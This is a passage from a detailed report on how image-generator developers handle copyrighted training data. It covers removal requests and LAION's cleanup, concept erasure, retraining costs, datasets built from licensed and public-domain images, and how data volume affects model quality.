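| Stanford Internet Observatory | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| Total without overlaps | – | 2,236 |

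Only one match came from the hash of a web address, and the rest came from file hashes. LAION had computed the file hashes in early 2023, originally to let users detect whether somebody had swapped the picture behind a link.

LAION released the cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024, more than eight months after the withdrawal. LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound on the number of links to abuse images known to its partners, because many of the links were probably dead. But the file hashes match only identical files, so a resized copy of a listed picture could have been missed. Thiel's investigation had also used perceptual hashes.

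Revising LAION-5B did not change the copies already distributed, and 404 Media (2024) noted that anyone who had downloaded the dataset had the links. LAION's solution was to let these users compare their list with the new one and delete any entries that were not in the new one. The comparison doesn't reveal which links were illegal, because LAION had also removed tens of millions of other entries that its filters rated as likely to be unsafe.

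Users have to update their own copies, and some do. For MONET, in 2026, Aubin and colleagues started from the older English list and dropped 1.29 million pictures that weren't in the safer version of the revised list. Nobody knows how many other holders of the older list have done the same.

This shows that a developer can remove images from a dataset of billions when somebody supplies a list of them. The child-protection organisations can compile such a list because the material is illegal for almost anyone to have, so one decision about a picture applies to every user. No comparable list exists for copyrighted images, and a single decision about each picture wouldn't work because some users are allowed to use it and others are not.

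A list of works whose owners object would be more realistic. A picture agency could supply fingerprints of its whole catalogue, and a developer could remove the matches much as LAION did. The fingerprints would need to be perceptual hashes or SSCD descriptors, since the agency's customers normally resize the pictures they buy. This would work well for large owners, but Ruiz would have to make her own list, and fan art would remain in the dataset in either case.

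### Dead links and changed pictures

Datasets distributed as lists of links also lose images when links stop working, even if nobody edits the lists. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) found that about 10% of the LAION-5B links tested no longer worked. CommonPool has also lost images.

Some of these pictures had certainly been online. Hong and colleagues looked up 1,000 failed CommonPool links in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. The archive had records for 21.3% of them, mostly from before 2022.

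This gives owners some control. If Ruiz gets the file deleted from the blog's server, nobody who downloads the list later will get the picture from that address. But the picture also disappears from the blog, and the travel site's copy can still be downloaded. Companies that downloaded the picture earlier keep their files. Most links probably die because a site closes or reorganises its pages, so a dead link is weak evidence that the owner objected.

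Lee and colleagues point out that an owner can also put a different picture at the same address. The list would then pair the old caption with the new image, and deleting by address would remove the wrong picture. Users can reject any file that has changed by checking it against LAION's file hashes, but this would also reject the original photograph if the website had only recompressed it.

Dead links make it harder to find out which images a model was trained on. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* couldn't guarantee that every picture on its list of Stable Diffusion's training data had been used, because a link might have been dead or changed by the time of training. An owner whose picture has since disappeared can't be sure it was used either.

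Withdrawing a work is much easier when a dataset hosts its own images. Meyer and colleagues host the images in Public Domain 12M themselves, and when one must be removed, they replace it with a similar image from about 25 million spares. Every later download contains the replacement, but earlier downloads still contain the removed image.

### Models trained before the removal

Deleting a picture's row from a dataset doesn't undo the changes that training on the picture has already made to a model's weights. The day after LAION withdrew its data, Fortune (2023) reported that an older version of Stable Diffusion was still built into other applications and tools.

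When the cleaned dataset came out eight months later, Thiel praised it but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models". ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that one older version of Stable Diffusion remained easily accessible until the company Runway took it down that week. People who had already downloaded the model could presumably keep using it.

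The surest way to remove a work's influence is to train a new model without it. According to Ren and colleagues, training Stable Diffusion 1.4 took 150,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that would cost $300,000, excluding staff and failed attempts. The model dates from 2022, and the larger models companies now sell presumably cost many times more to train.

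A developer can reasonably retrain periodically, collecting removal requests and leaving all the works out of its next model, which it will probably train anyway. If 10,000 owners had asked by then, even a special $300,000 run would cost $30 per owner. Spending that much each time somebody like Ruiz asks for one picture to be removed would be absurd, so retraining is impractical as an immediate remedy.

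Retraining also works only as well as the search for images to delete. If the developer deletes Nintendo's own pictures of Mario but misses the fan art, the new model may still draw him.

### Suppressing a concept in a finished model

Researchers have looked for cheaper ways to stop a finished model from producing a particular character, logo, artist's style or ordinary object, which they call "concept erasure". Some methods edit the parts of the model that connect words to images. Others fine-tune the model so that naming the concept in a prompt steers the output away from it.

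Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, use a version of the second approach. The method gives the model a new target for its noise prediction:

ε* = ε₀(∅) − λ[ε₀(c) − ε₀(∅)]

Here ε₀(c) is the original model's prediction when the prompt describes the concept c, and ε₀(∅) is its prediction without a prompt. The difference in the brackets is the direction in which the prompt normally steers the picture. The minus sign reverses that direction, and λ sets how strongly the picture is steered away from c. Fine-tuning adjusts the model to predict ε* when given a prompt for c, so that asking for the concept steers the picture away from it.

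*EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) tested five suppression methods on 206 concepts, including 30 company logos. Suppressing one concept took 30 to 3,000 seconds, so suppressing a thousand one after another would take about 8 hours to 35 days. Most methods preserved general image quality, but the altered models took two to eight times as long to produce an image.

The methods did fairly well when the prompt named the concept, but most did noticeably worse when it only described the concept. This suggests that they had mainly broken the link between the name and the image. For example, a model that no longer responded properly to "Converse" could still draw the logo when the prompt described the company's black canvas shoes. Most methods also made the model worse at drawing similar things that weren't meant to be removed.

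Later training can undo the suppression too. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on an unrelated subject often made suppressed concepts easier to produce. People routinely fine-tune open models, for instance to get pictures of their own dog. The team's own method held up better, but they acknowledge that neither it nor similar methods can guarantee that a model won't relearn a concept from new examples. The results for copyright are a little more encouraging. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that most of the styles and copyrighted concepts they tested came back only to a limited extent, although a model may still contain a concept that doesn't appear in its output.

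Retraining a model without certain works can't prevent it from being taught them later either. Ren and colleagues trained a model on their filtered photographs and then taught it the styles of 17 artists, using between 9 and 50 paintings for each. When participants compared its pictures with those of Stable Diffusion 1.4 prompted with the artist's name, 76% preferred the new model's style. Copyright usually doesn't protect a style as such, but the experiment shows how little material somebody needs to add back what a developer has left out.

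| | Retraining without the work | Suppressing a concept |
|---|---|---|
| Computing needed | 150,000 A100 hours for Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 30 to 3,000 seconds per concept |
| Effect | Removes the influence of every picture that the developer found and deleted | Makes the concept harder to produce |
| Main weakness | Missed copies and depictions still teach the model | Descriptions or later fine-tuning can bring the concept back |
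| Older models that people have downloaded | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Suppression suits Nintendo better than Ruiz because Mario has a name and a recognisable appearance that the method can target. Ruiz's photograph has no similar identifier. Suppressing "two boats moored in fog" would affect every foggy harbour the model can draw, and no prompt isolates the small contribution her picture made to how the model draws water or rope.

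A company that runs its model on its own servers has further options because it controls the prompts that go in and the images that come out. OpenAI's DALL·E rewrote users' prompts to avoid copyrighted characters. Luxi He and colleagues found that rewriting prompts wasn't enough on its own and worked better with a negative prompt, an instruction that steers the model away from listed features such as Mario's red hat. The company can suppress a character quickly, filter out images that still show it, and leave the works out of the next model's training data. If it has published the weights, it can offer people a corrected version, but it can't make them replace the old one.

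## Building a dataset from licensed and public-domain images

A developer can also build a dataset using only images it knows are in the public domain or licensed for its use. It doesn't have to work out whether an undocumented image is copyrighted, because it leaves all such images out. A copyrighted photograph is included only if its owner offers it on terms the developer can accept. But this approach also excludes free images that nobody has labelled, and those that remain may be too few or too unrepresentative to train a good model.

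Developers have searched web datasets for images they were cleared to use, started from collections that record a licence for each image, and bought licences from picture agencies.

### The licensed part of LAION-5B

Because LAION-5B already exists, the easiest approach would be to extract the images that are clearly licensed. Shcherbakov and colleagues studied what such a subset would contain. *Licensing, Copyright and AI Training Data* (Peukert, Dalaud and Shcherbakov, 2024), an early outline that covers 2 billion images, describes the study's design. The team recorded which images had a clear licence and which had an owner it could infer, then compared those images with the full dataset to estimate how the mix of subjects would change if owners enforced copyright at scale.

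Keeping only images known to be licensed or in the public domain would leave very little of the dataset. *The Law and Economics of Generative AI and Copyright* (Cooper, Martens and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that found licence information for fewer than 1 in 1,000 entries. That is under 5.9 million images, of which fewer than 600,000 are clearly free for unrestricted use.

The images that remain are also unrepresentative. Shcherbakov and colleagues report that filtering by licence introduces "severe bias". This is to be expected, since those who openly license their pictures tend to be hobby photographers, museums and encyclopaedia editors. A shop selling heart-shaped sunglasses has no reason to put an open licence on its product photographs, so a dataset of openly licensed images would contain few pictures of such sunglasses.

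Peukert (2025), in *The economics of copyright and AI*, a report for the European Parliament, expresses the loss as a formula. If a share σ of all works is available for training, the value of the resulting AI is multiplied by

θ(σ) = σ^γ, with γ = 2.88

With an exponent of 2.88, losing half of the works removes about 86% of the value, compared with 50% for an exponent of 1. Peukert derived the exponent from the LAION study, which grouped pictures with similar content into clusters. These clusters show how unevenly the licensed works are spread across subjects.

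The study also supplied the participation rates. About 7 in 10,000 rightsholders had opted in, presumably by attaching a licence, and about 2 in 100 had opted out. Putting these into the formula gives a very lopsided result:

| Rule | Works available | Value left, by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Use unless the owner objects | 98% | 94% |
| Use only if the owner has agreed | 0.07% | Less than a billionth |

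The second row is hard to take literally for two reasons. First, nobody was paying owners to opt in when the team measured the rate, and more would presumably agree for money, as Peukert's model assumes. Second, the calculation treats a share of rightsholders as a share of works. A few stock-photo agencies account for most of the opted-out works, so the true loss under an opt-out rule may be larger than 2%, and it would fall mainly on the kinds of pictures that agencies sell.

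Still, the direction seems right. Shcherbakov and colleagues conclude that an opt-out rule can be more practical and less distorting than asking permission first, but they consider only which existing pictures a developer can get. After also considering the incentive to make new pictures, Peukert ranks an unpaid exception with opt-outs last of four policies, because owners earn nothing and the dataset still shrinks.

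### Licences that never reached the dataset

The 0.01% figure measures how many licences survived LAION's collection process, and far more exist. ML6, an AI company that set out to gather a Creative Commons image dataset from the public web, cites an estimate of over 2 billion works under these licences. (It also describes the pictures as "copyright-free", which is wrong, since a Creative Commons licence only works if somebody holds the copyright.)

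So a developer might do better by going back to the web pages to look for licences, as a Dutch project has done for text. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches the full code of pages in Common Crawl for licence links and licence fields. It records where on the page each licence appeared and whether a page's licences contradict each other. Across seven snapshots and eight languages, it found about 148 million pages with a Creative Commons licence, including duplicates.

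Many of those labels are misleading. For example, a footer may mention a licence that permits reuse with credit but covers only the website's icons. The team wanted no false positives, so it grouped the pages by site, dropped sites with unsuitable licences, and kept only licences in the header or footer, where they usually apply to the whole site.

Pictures would be harder than text, because a licence in a blog's footer may cover the blogger's writing but not the photographs, which can come from anywhere. A licence next to one photograph may cover only that one. If Ruiz's blog had a Creative Commons footer, a program following the Dutch rules would probably accept the page, and the developer would get her photograph under terms she never chose.

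### CommonCanvas and its 70 million photographs

Some websites ask people to choose a licence when they upload a picture, which avoids most of this guesswork. The photo-sharing site Flickr is the largest such source for image training. *CommonCanvas* (Gokaslan, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) used Flickr pictures from an older research collection, YFCC100M, to build CommonCatalog, a dataset of about 70 million Creative Commons images. That is more than a hundred times the number of clearly unrestricted pictures in LAION-5B, although most of the images in CommonCatalog come with conditions.

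*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (Cooper, 2024), a dissertation by a member of the team, explains two problems the team had to solve. Almost none of the images had a usable caption, and there were only about 3% as many images as in the English part of LAION-5B.

To find out whether 3% was enough, the team first trained the design of Stable Diffusion 2 on that share of LAION's own data, regardless of licence. This model, SD2-90M, was as good as the public Stable Diffusion 2, so a model of that size apparently didn't benefit from the other 97%. The team then trained the CommonCanvas models on CommonCatalog, with captions written by a program, and asked people to compare their pictures with those from SD2-90M, using a public list of test prompts called Parti Prompts. The largest CommonCanvas model did about as well as SD2-90M.

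This comparison is the best evidence that a cleared dataset can match an uncleared one, because the same team trained both models with much the same methods. But it favours CommonCanvas in one respect, because the largest CommonCanvas model uses the bigger network of SDXL, the successor to Stable Diffusion 2. It may have needed that stronger design to make up for weaker data.

Some of the images behind that result have licences that forbid commercial use. A company would need the smaller commercial set, and it would have even fewer images if it wanted no condition except credit. For MONET, Aubin and colleagues started with the CommonCatalog images that require only credit, which number 14.6 million, about a fifth of the total.

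The result doesn't fit Peukert's formula very well. With 3% of the works available, the formula predicts that about 0.004% of the value remains, yet people rated CommonCanvas's pictures as highly as those of a model trained on web data. The formula and the ratings don't measure quite the same thing. CommonCatalog isn't a random 3% of LAION, and a list of test prompts can't show whether a model can draw the thousands of rarer subjects that users might ask for. Still, the formula must exaggerate what developers lose, since it implies that CommonCanvas is practically worthless.

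CommonCatalog also has gaps. Its images come from YFCC100M, which was released in 2014, so a model trained only on them has no examples of phones, cars or hairstyles from the past decade. Flickr users chose what to upload, so the dataset has many pictures of holidays and pets but fewer of packaging or interior design.

### Captions written by a program

CommonCanvas depends on synthetic captions, which a program generates from the images. The team used BLIP-2, a public captioning model. If Ruiz had uploaded her photograph to Flickr under the file name "IMG_4471", BLIP-2 might have captioned it "two boats in the fog on a canal", which is more useful for training than the file name.

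Captioning images is now fairly cheap. Meyer and colleagues, who built Public Domain 12M, captioned 29 million images in about 18 days on eight A100 chips. That is roughly 3,500 chip-hours, or $7,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. Aubin and colleagues used about forty times as much computing to caption MONET, partly because they had several models describe each image at different lengths. They did this because captions from a single model are all alike, and a model trained on them handles prompts in other styles less well.

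Missing text is therefore no longer a serious obstacle, and web datasets have lost part of their advantage, which was that every picture came with text. Developers even replace existing captions. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) reports that models follow prompts better when trained on captions rewritten in a fixed structure.

Synthetic captions lose some information. A captioning program can identify two boats in a photo but usually not the town they are in, which the photographer would often have written down. A model trained only on synthetic captions may draw harbours well but be unable to draw a particular one.

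Captions also reflect what the captioning program learned from its own training data, which for BLIP-2 included LAION pictures. Meyer and colleagues call one result "style leakage". Suppose the program is given a poster from 1900 that resembles a living illustrator's work, and it puts the illustrator's name in the caption. The image model then learns to connect the name with that style. Anyone who prompts it with the name gets consistent results and may wrongly conclude that the illustrator's pictures were in the dataset.

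To reduce this, the team compared its captions with a list of artists from Midjourney and deleted every mention of an artist who was still alive after 1954. This works only for artists on the list. Descriptions that identify a style without naming anyone also remain, but they don't tie the style to a living artist.

### Spider-Man in a Creative Commons model

Protected characters are a more serious problem. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) shows pictures from CommonCanvas-XL-C, a version of CommonCanvas trained only on photographs licensed for commercial use. The model produced a recognisable Spider-Man when prompted with "Spider Man", and it also drew Mickey Mouse, Darth Vader and Iron Man.

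The paper states that the training data contains no copyrighted imagery of these characters, but it prints images labelled as examples from the dataset next to the generated Spider-Man and Mickey Mouse. These are presumably photographs of costumes, toys or statues. The photographer can license the photograph, but Marvel and Disney still own the characters, so an accurate licence label may not cover everything in the picture.

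The examples don't show how often this happens. The paper gives the settings for each picture, and most use a guidance scale of 10 or more, which pushes the model harder towards the prompt than usual. The prompts also had to name the character. But a company that bought this model to avoid disputes with Disney could still face them.

Even when developers clear the images they train a model on, its other components may have been trained on uncleared ones. Stable Diffusion 2, on which CommonCanvas is based, processes prompts with a component trained on LAION's images and captions. Ren and colleagues avoided this in their photograph-only model by using a component trained only on text.

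### Public Domain 12M

Spawning, the company behind Source.Plus, took a stricter approach and accepted only pictures whose source marks them as public domain or CC0. Meyer and colleagues collected about 38 million:

| Source | Pictures | What the team checked |
|---|---|---|
| Museums, libraries, archives and galleries | 23.1 million | Licence field in the institution's own records |
| Wikimedia Commons | 11.3 million | Licence category, then users' tags that suggested another licence or an AI-generated picture |
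| iNaturalist, a site for sightings of plants and animals | 3.2 million | Licence field |

For the last two, the team waited two weeks between reading the records and downloading the pictures, to give volunteer moderators time to catch bad uploads. It also checked every address against the Do Not Train Registry and found no opt-outs.

About a quarter of the pictures were scans of pages containing only text. The team set these aside, removed very small images and near-duplicates, and ranked the rest with a program that predicts how attractive people will find a picture. The team kept the top half, 12.4 million images.

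That number is partly a choice, because the team wanted to match the size of Conceptual 12M, a well-known web dataset, so that researchers could swap one for the other. Peukert compares the 12.4 million images with LAION's 5 billion and takes the difference as a sign that the public domain is probably tiny. The comparison understates what is available, because Spawning had collected three times as many images, 38 million, and Source.Plus has kept the rest. Even so, 38 million is less than 1% of LAION-5B.

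Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that the collection over-represents Western countries and older material. Most of it comes from institutions that could afford to digitise their holdings, and copyright has expired mainly on works made before about 1930. The iNaturalist photographs are recent, but they show living things such as beetles and mushrooms. A model trained only on this dataset should therefore do well with botanical engravings but poorly with modern objects such as laptops.

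The collection complements CommonCatalog, a set of Flickr photographs, by adding paintings and prints from museums. Neither dataset has much commercial design or recent illustration, because people who make these for a living rarely give them away.

### How reliable the labels are

All of these datasets rely on somebody else's statement that a picture is free to use. A museum has usually researched its holdings, so its label deserves some trust, and when the same picture came from several places, Meyer and colleagues kept the museum's copy. But museums also sometimes claim rights to pictures that are free to use, as Schultz found with the Napoleon profile, and a dataset that accepts only explicit permission will leave such pictures out.

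Sites where anybody can upload are less reliable. If a stranger put Ruiz's photograph on Flickr with a Creative Commons licence, the licence would be void, and CommonCatalog would have no way to detect that. The travel site that copied her picture could also wrongly apply such a licence to it.

The Spawning team manually reviewed more than 0.1% of its dataset, or at least 12,400 images, paying special attention to doubtful copyright labels. If reviewers found no errors in a random sample of that size, the true error rate would very likely be below 0.025%, or about 3,000 images in the whole dataset. The team did draw random samples, but the paper doesn't report how many wrong labels the team found. A reviewer can spot an implausible label on a modern photograph but can't see that the uploader wasn't the photographer.

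Later users can also lose track of the licence labels. Cooper, Martens and colleagues report that an audit of AI data repositories found missing, wrong or ambiguous licence information for about 65% of datasets. For example, MONET's list of sources gives a licence for Megalith-10M, a collection of Flickr pictures, but that licence applies only to the metadata.

A few wrong copyright labels in PD12M are much easier to correct than LAION-5B's billions of pictures with no such labels, nearly all of them unlicensed. The PD12M team can fix errors because the source of each picture can be looked up. Anyone can also flag a picture on Source.Plus, which hides it until a reviewer has made a decision.

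### What the licence conditions require

Even when every image's licence is labelled correctly, a developer still has to work out what the licences require. *Copyright challenges in open-source AI development in the European Union* (Drabczyk and Tarkowski, 2026) lists openly licensed content as a separate challenge, alongside opt-outs and memorisation. Creative Commons wrote its licences for people who reuse a particular work, and it isn't obvious how the conditions apply to a model trained on 70 million works.

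Two recent datasets draw the line in different places:

| Licence | Condition | GPT-NL corpus (text) | Public Domain 12M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public domain or CC0 | None | Kept | Kept |
| Attribution | Name the author | Kept | Left out |
| Share-alike | Publish adaptations under the same licence | Left out | Left out |
| Non-commercial | No commercial use | Left out | Left out |
| No derivatives | No sharing of adapted versions | Left out | Left out |

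No court has settled whether a trained model counts as an adaptation of its training data, so Van Oort and colleagues cautiously assume that it might. If it does, developers can't use a work whose licence forbids derivatives, and a single share-alike work could oblige them to publish the whole model under the same licence. Van Oort and colleagues therefore excluded all of Wikipedia's text.

Meyer and colleagues also exclude works that require only credit, because nobody knows what would satisfy that condition. A dataset can include a column of photographers' names, and a model could be released with a list of all 70 million, but nobody would read a list that long. Thousands of photographs influence a generated picture of a harbour, and there is no accepted way to identify them.

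These conditions matter only if the developer needs permission. A developer whose training is lawful under fair use or the European mining exception can train without accepting any licence, although that does not settle whether they can distribute copies of the images, as MONET does. Openly licensed datasets therefore help most if courts decide that training requires permission, but the unclear conditions would then become a problem. Only the public-domain images are safe either way, provided they are labelled correctly.

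### Buying licences

Picture agencies already have contracts with photographers, so a developer can get millions of documented pictures from one seller. In April 2024, Freepik's chief executive told Reuters that the company had licensed most of its 200 million images to two large technology companies at 2 to 4 cents each. At that price, 100 million pictures cost $2 million to $4 million. A set as large as Re-LAION-5B would cost $110 million to $220 million, about as much as paying people to look at each picture for ten seconds, but no group of agencies has that many pictures to sell.

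Several companies sell or give away image generators that they trained this way:

| Model | Where the pictures came from | How the owners are paid |
|---|---|---|
| Adobe Firefly (2023) | Adobe's stock library, openly licensed works and the public domain | A bonus based on the number of pictures and past sales |
| Getty's generator (2023) | Getty's own creative library, without its news photographs | A yearly share of the tool's revenue |
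| Bria's models | Agencies and other licensed collections | Payments based on an estimate of which pictures influenced each output |
| F Lite (2025) | About 80 million pictures from Freepik | – |

Outsiders can verify little of this because the companies keep their training pictures private. That matters because "licensed" can be interpreted broadly. In April 2024, Bloomberg reported that about 5% of the pictures used to train Firefly were AI-generated, some of them by Midjourney. Contributors had uploaded them to Adobe's stock library, so they counted as licensed. Adobe replied that it checks all submissions for protected characters, logos and artists' names. That check may well work, but Midjourney was trained on scraped pictures, so Firefly's training data indirectly included some of what Adobe had promised to avoid. MONET's synthetic pictures have the same weakness.

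Some of Adobe's contributors also objected to Adobe treating their agreement to the stock library's terms as permission to train, because they had agreed years before image generators existed. That agreement may be enough legally, but many of them wouldn't call it consent. A photographer who uploaded pictures in 2015 expected to earn money from customers who needed pictures, and the generator now competes for those customers.

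Bria's payment scheme comes closest to rewarding the photographers whose work the model uses, but it depends on the company's own estimate of their influence, and there is no agreed way to measure that. Adobe's bonus and Getty's revenue share are cruder but easier to check.

None of this helps much with pictures outside the agencies. Finding and negotiating with individual owners is expensive. For books, Peukert cites a European Commission study in which clearing the rights could cost 20 to 50 times as much as scanning. At 3 cents a picture, writing to Ruiz wouldn't be worth anybody's time. She would have to join an agency, or a collecting society that licenses work for many artists. Peukert found that such societies keep about 10% of what they collect on average, though the sample has few societies for visual artists.

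Buying from a few large sellers also affects competition. Cooper, Martens and colleagues warn that exclusive deals concentrate access to data in the companies that can afford them, and that the pictures on offer are again unrepresentative. Stock libraries, for example, contain many pictures of smiling people in offices. Getty's generator was trained without news photographs, so it can't be expected to draw a recognisable politician, which Getty regards as an advantage.

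### Which competitors these models match

CommonCanvas matched Stable Diffusion 2, which came out in November 2022. Stability AI had already replaced that model with SDXL when the first version of the CommonCanvas paper appeared in October 2023. The best controlled comparison therefore shows a model trained on a cleared dataset matching one that was about a year old. Anyone choosing an image generator in late 2026 would consider both obsolete.

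It is much harder to tell how much quality the commercial models lose by using licensed data. Firefly and its rivals differ not only in their training images but also in network size, captions and later training, so a ranking of the finished products can't isolate the effect of the data. In 2025, Adobe began offering image models from Google, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs alongside its own in the Firefly app. This suggests that some customers weren't fully satisfied with the licensed model, although they may also have wanted variety.

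The number of available pictures may no longer be the main limit. *How far can we go with ImageNet for Text-to-Image generation?* (2025) describes models trained only on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million labelled photographs, that beat some models trained on a thousand times as much data. ImageNet isn't a cleared dataset, since its makers gathered the photographs from the web, and the paper says that such models don't replace large-scale ones. Still, the results suggest that good captions and careful training can largely make up for having far fewer pictures.

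MONET also supports this: the model trained on its 104 million pictures slightly outscored Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a 2024 model, on GenEval. CommonCatalog and the non-document part of Spawning's collection together contain about 99 million pictures. If these were captioned as carefully as MONET's, a model trained on them might reach a similar level, two years behind the newest models instead of four. This is a guess, because MONET also benefited from attractive web pictures and the output of other generators. The 99 million also include tens of millions of pictures whose licenses forbid commercial use. A company would have to replace those with pictures licensed for commercial use, which would cost a few million dollars at most at Freepik's prices.

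## What broad source material adds to a model

Models trained on licensed and public-domain pictures have so far matched web-trained models that were already a year or more old. Developers who train on the open web argue that the pictures they would lose make a real difference, but they rarely say which pictures matter or what each kind contributes.

In evidence dated 5 December 2023, OpenAI (2024) told a House of Lords committee that "it would be impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials". Its reason was that copyright covers almost everything people produce, including blog posts, photographs and scraps of code. OpenAI added that training only on books and drawings from more than a century ago might be "an interesting experiment", but the result would not meet the needs of today's citizens.

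This is probably true as written, but it leaves out copyrighted works that developers have permission to use, such as the licensed photographs in CommonCatalog. OpenAI compared unlimited use with century-old drawings and didn't consider the options in between, although the same document lists licensed material as one of its three sources of training data. The inquiry was about language models, and OpenAI gave no measurements for images.

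Senator Tillis asked what would affect Stability AI's choice between copyrighted and non-copyrighted material. Brooks (2023), the company's head of public policy, replied in *Response to questions from Senator Tillis for Mr. Ben Brooks* that training was fair use and that large and diverse datasets are "essential to make AI safer, more effective, and less biased". That is a reason to want many varied pictures, whether or not they are copyrighted. Brooks also promised that Stability AI would honour more than 160 million opt-outs, so the company evidently thought it could do without those pictures.

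That autumn, both companies told the US Copyright Office that training is fair use (Complete Music Update, 2023). By 2025, OpenAI was putting more emphasis on competition between countries. In March of that year, it urged the White House to protect fair use. It assumed that the data was valuable and argued that, without fair use, Chinese developers would have access to data that American ones lacked.

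A training program receives a picture's pixels and its caption but no information about the owner, so ownership can't improve a model directly. It can matter only because copyrighted pictures tend to be more numerous, more recent or more polished than free ones, or because they show something that somebody owns, such as Spider-Man. The developers' case therefore consists of several separate claims:

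| Claimed benefit | How it would work | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| More examples | The model depends less on the oddities of any one picture | A large number of pictures |
| Rare subjects | The model sees each subject often enough to learn it | Enough pictures of each subject |
| Present-day objects and culture | The model sees things that didn't exist a century ago | Recent pictures |
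| Range of artistic style | The model sees many ways of painting and drawing | Pictures of art |
| Professional quality | The model imitates good lighting and composition | Well-made, well-captioned pictures |
| Fairer representation | The model sees people whom free collections leave out | Pictures of those people |

### More pictures of everything

Gokaslan and colleagues matched Stable Diffusion 2 using only 3% of LAION's pictures. This is the cleanest test of the effect of number alone, because they changed the number of pictures but not their source.

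Ren and colleagues give a rougher comparison of three models. They tested each on the COCO photographs:

| Model | Training pictures | A100 chip-hours | FID (lower is better) | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues' photograph-only model | 9 million | 11,432 | 23.60 | 0.23 |
| CommonCanvas, smaller version | 30 million | 73,800 | 8.23 | 0.27 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 600 million | 150,000 | 12.54 | 0.27 |

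Stable Diffusion was trained on 20 times as many pictures as CommonCanvas, but on COCO it matched the prompts no better and had a worse FID. COCO favors CommonCanvas because both use photographs from Flickr. When the team tested the models on photographs like those in its own training set, its model had the best FID of the three, at 12.12. The ranking therefore depends heavily on how closely the test pictures resemble the training pictures. The model trained on the smallest dataset may also have done poorly on COCO because the team trained it for far fewer hours.

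Beyond some tens of millions of pictures, increasing the number alone seems to help little, at least for models of that generation and for everyday subjects. Larger models can presumably use more. But COCO mostly shows things like dogs, kitchens and buses, and developers could reasonably reply that they need billions of pictures for everything else.

### How many pictures a rare subject needs

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) studied how a model's performance on a concept depends on how often that concept appears in the training data in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*. They collected 4,029 concepts, mostly objects, from 27 standard tests and counted them in five image-text datasets of 3 million to 400 million pairs each. They counted a pair only if the concept appeared both in the caption and in the tags a program assigned to the image. They compared these counts with the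 performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators.

The scores rose in a straight line as the counts rose exponentially:

score = a + b × log₁₀(n)

Here n is the number of pairs showing the concept, and a and b depend on the model and the test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a and b are both 10:

| Pictures of the subject | Score |
|---|---|
| 100 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 40 |
| 10,000 | 50 |
| 100,000 | 60 |

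Each further 10 points costs ten times as many pictures. The first step in the table takes 900 more and the last takes 90,000.

The same formula gives the drop in scores from deleting pictures. Deleting every marked picture in CommonPool would remove about 14% of the English pictures, and if every subject lost the same share, each score would fall by only 0.7 points. Losing 90% would lower each score by 10 points, and losing 99% would lower it by 20. But the losses would be uneven, because Shcherbakov and colleagues found that filtering by licence distorts the mix of subjects. If professionals took 9,900 of the 10,000 pictures of fashion shows, a licence filter could leave 100, and the score for that subject would fall from 50 to 30.

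This is the best evidence for the developers' case, because more than two-thirds of the concepts hardly appeared in the datasets. Udandarao and colleagues built a test from 290 of the rarest, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. On this test, 40 CLIP models scored up to 20 percentage points lower than on ImageNet, although the gap was smaller for the most capable models. Three image generators also failed to draw many of the rare subjects, such as the ocarina, a small wind instrument.

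In two checks, frequency still predicted which concepts a model handled well. In the first, the team took a set of 200 million training pictures and removed the 50 million most similar to the test pictures. Performance dropped sharply, but the relationship held. It also held for models trained on 30 million synthetic pictures with a different mix of subjects. For the image generators, the main result concerns how attractive the pictures were, not whether they showed the right object, though the team reports similar trends for the match with the prompt and for human ratings. The study compares different subjects with one another. The team didn't delete pictures of one subject and retrain a model to see how much worse it got at drawing that subject.

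Collecting everything is also inefficient by this formula. A subject with 100 pictures gains 10 points whether the developer makes the whole dataset ten times larger or just adds 900 pictures of that subject. At Freepik's bulk price of about 3 cents, 900 pictures cost $27, though no agency would accept such a small order. Doing this for 50,000 rare subjects would take 45 million pictures and about $1.35 million. The developer would need to know which subjects were missing, and pictures of some subjects would not be for sale, but the expense is small compared with the cost of training a large model.

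A broad crawl may not offer a very different mix of subjects. Udandarao and colleagues compared how often each concept appeared in different datasets. The frequencies in a set of 15 million Flickr pictures had a correlation of 0.76 with those in LAION-400M, where 1 would mean the same proportions. CommonCatalog's photographs come from the same Flickr collection. The comparison covers only concepts that appear in standard tests, so it could easily miss subjects such as heart-shaped sunglasses.

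More pictures of a rare subject help a model learn it, whoever owns them, and such pictures can also be found in the public domain. Spawning's public-domain collection includes 3.2 million pictures of plants and animals, which may well cover the tropical kingbird better than a random part of the web does.

### Things that didn't exist a century ago

OpenAI's remark about century-old drawings is most convincing for modern objects such as laptops. Fine-tuning on a few examples could teach a model trained only on century-old pictures what one laptop looks like, but its training data would still lack modern desks, offices and the clothes of the people using laptops.

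Modern objects appear only in modern pictures, most of which are copyrighted, so the pictures that can teach a model about these objects are mostly copyrighted too. They are useful because they are recent, whether or not the developer has a licence to use them. A photograph of an electric car published on Wikimedia Commons under an open licence gives a model the same information as one with all rights reserved.

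Web datasets also go out of date. Hong, Agnew and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, looked up a million CommonPool addresses in the Wayback Machine. It had dates for 22.7% of them, the overwhelming majority first recorded within the previous ten years. CommonPool is therefore much more modern than the public domain, but its last snapshot is from 2022. A developer who wants pictures of things that appeared in 2026 has to collect new ones anyway, and could ask for permission while doing so.

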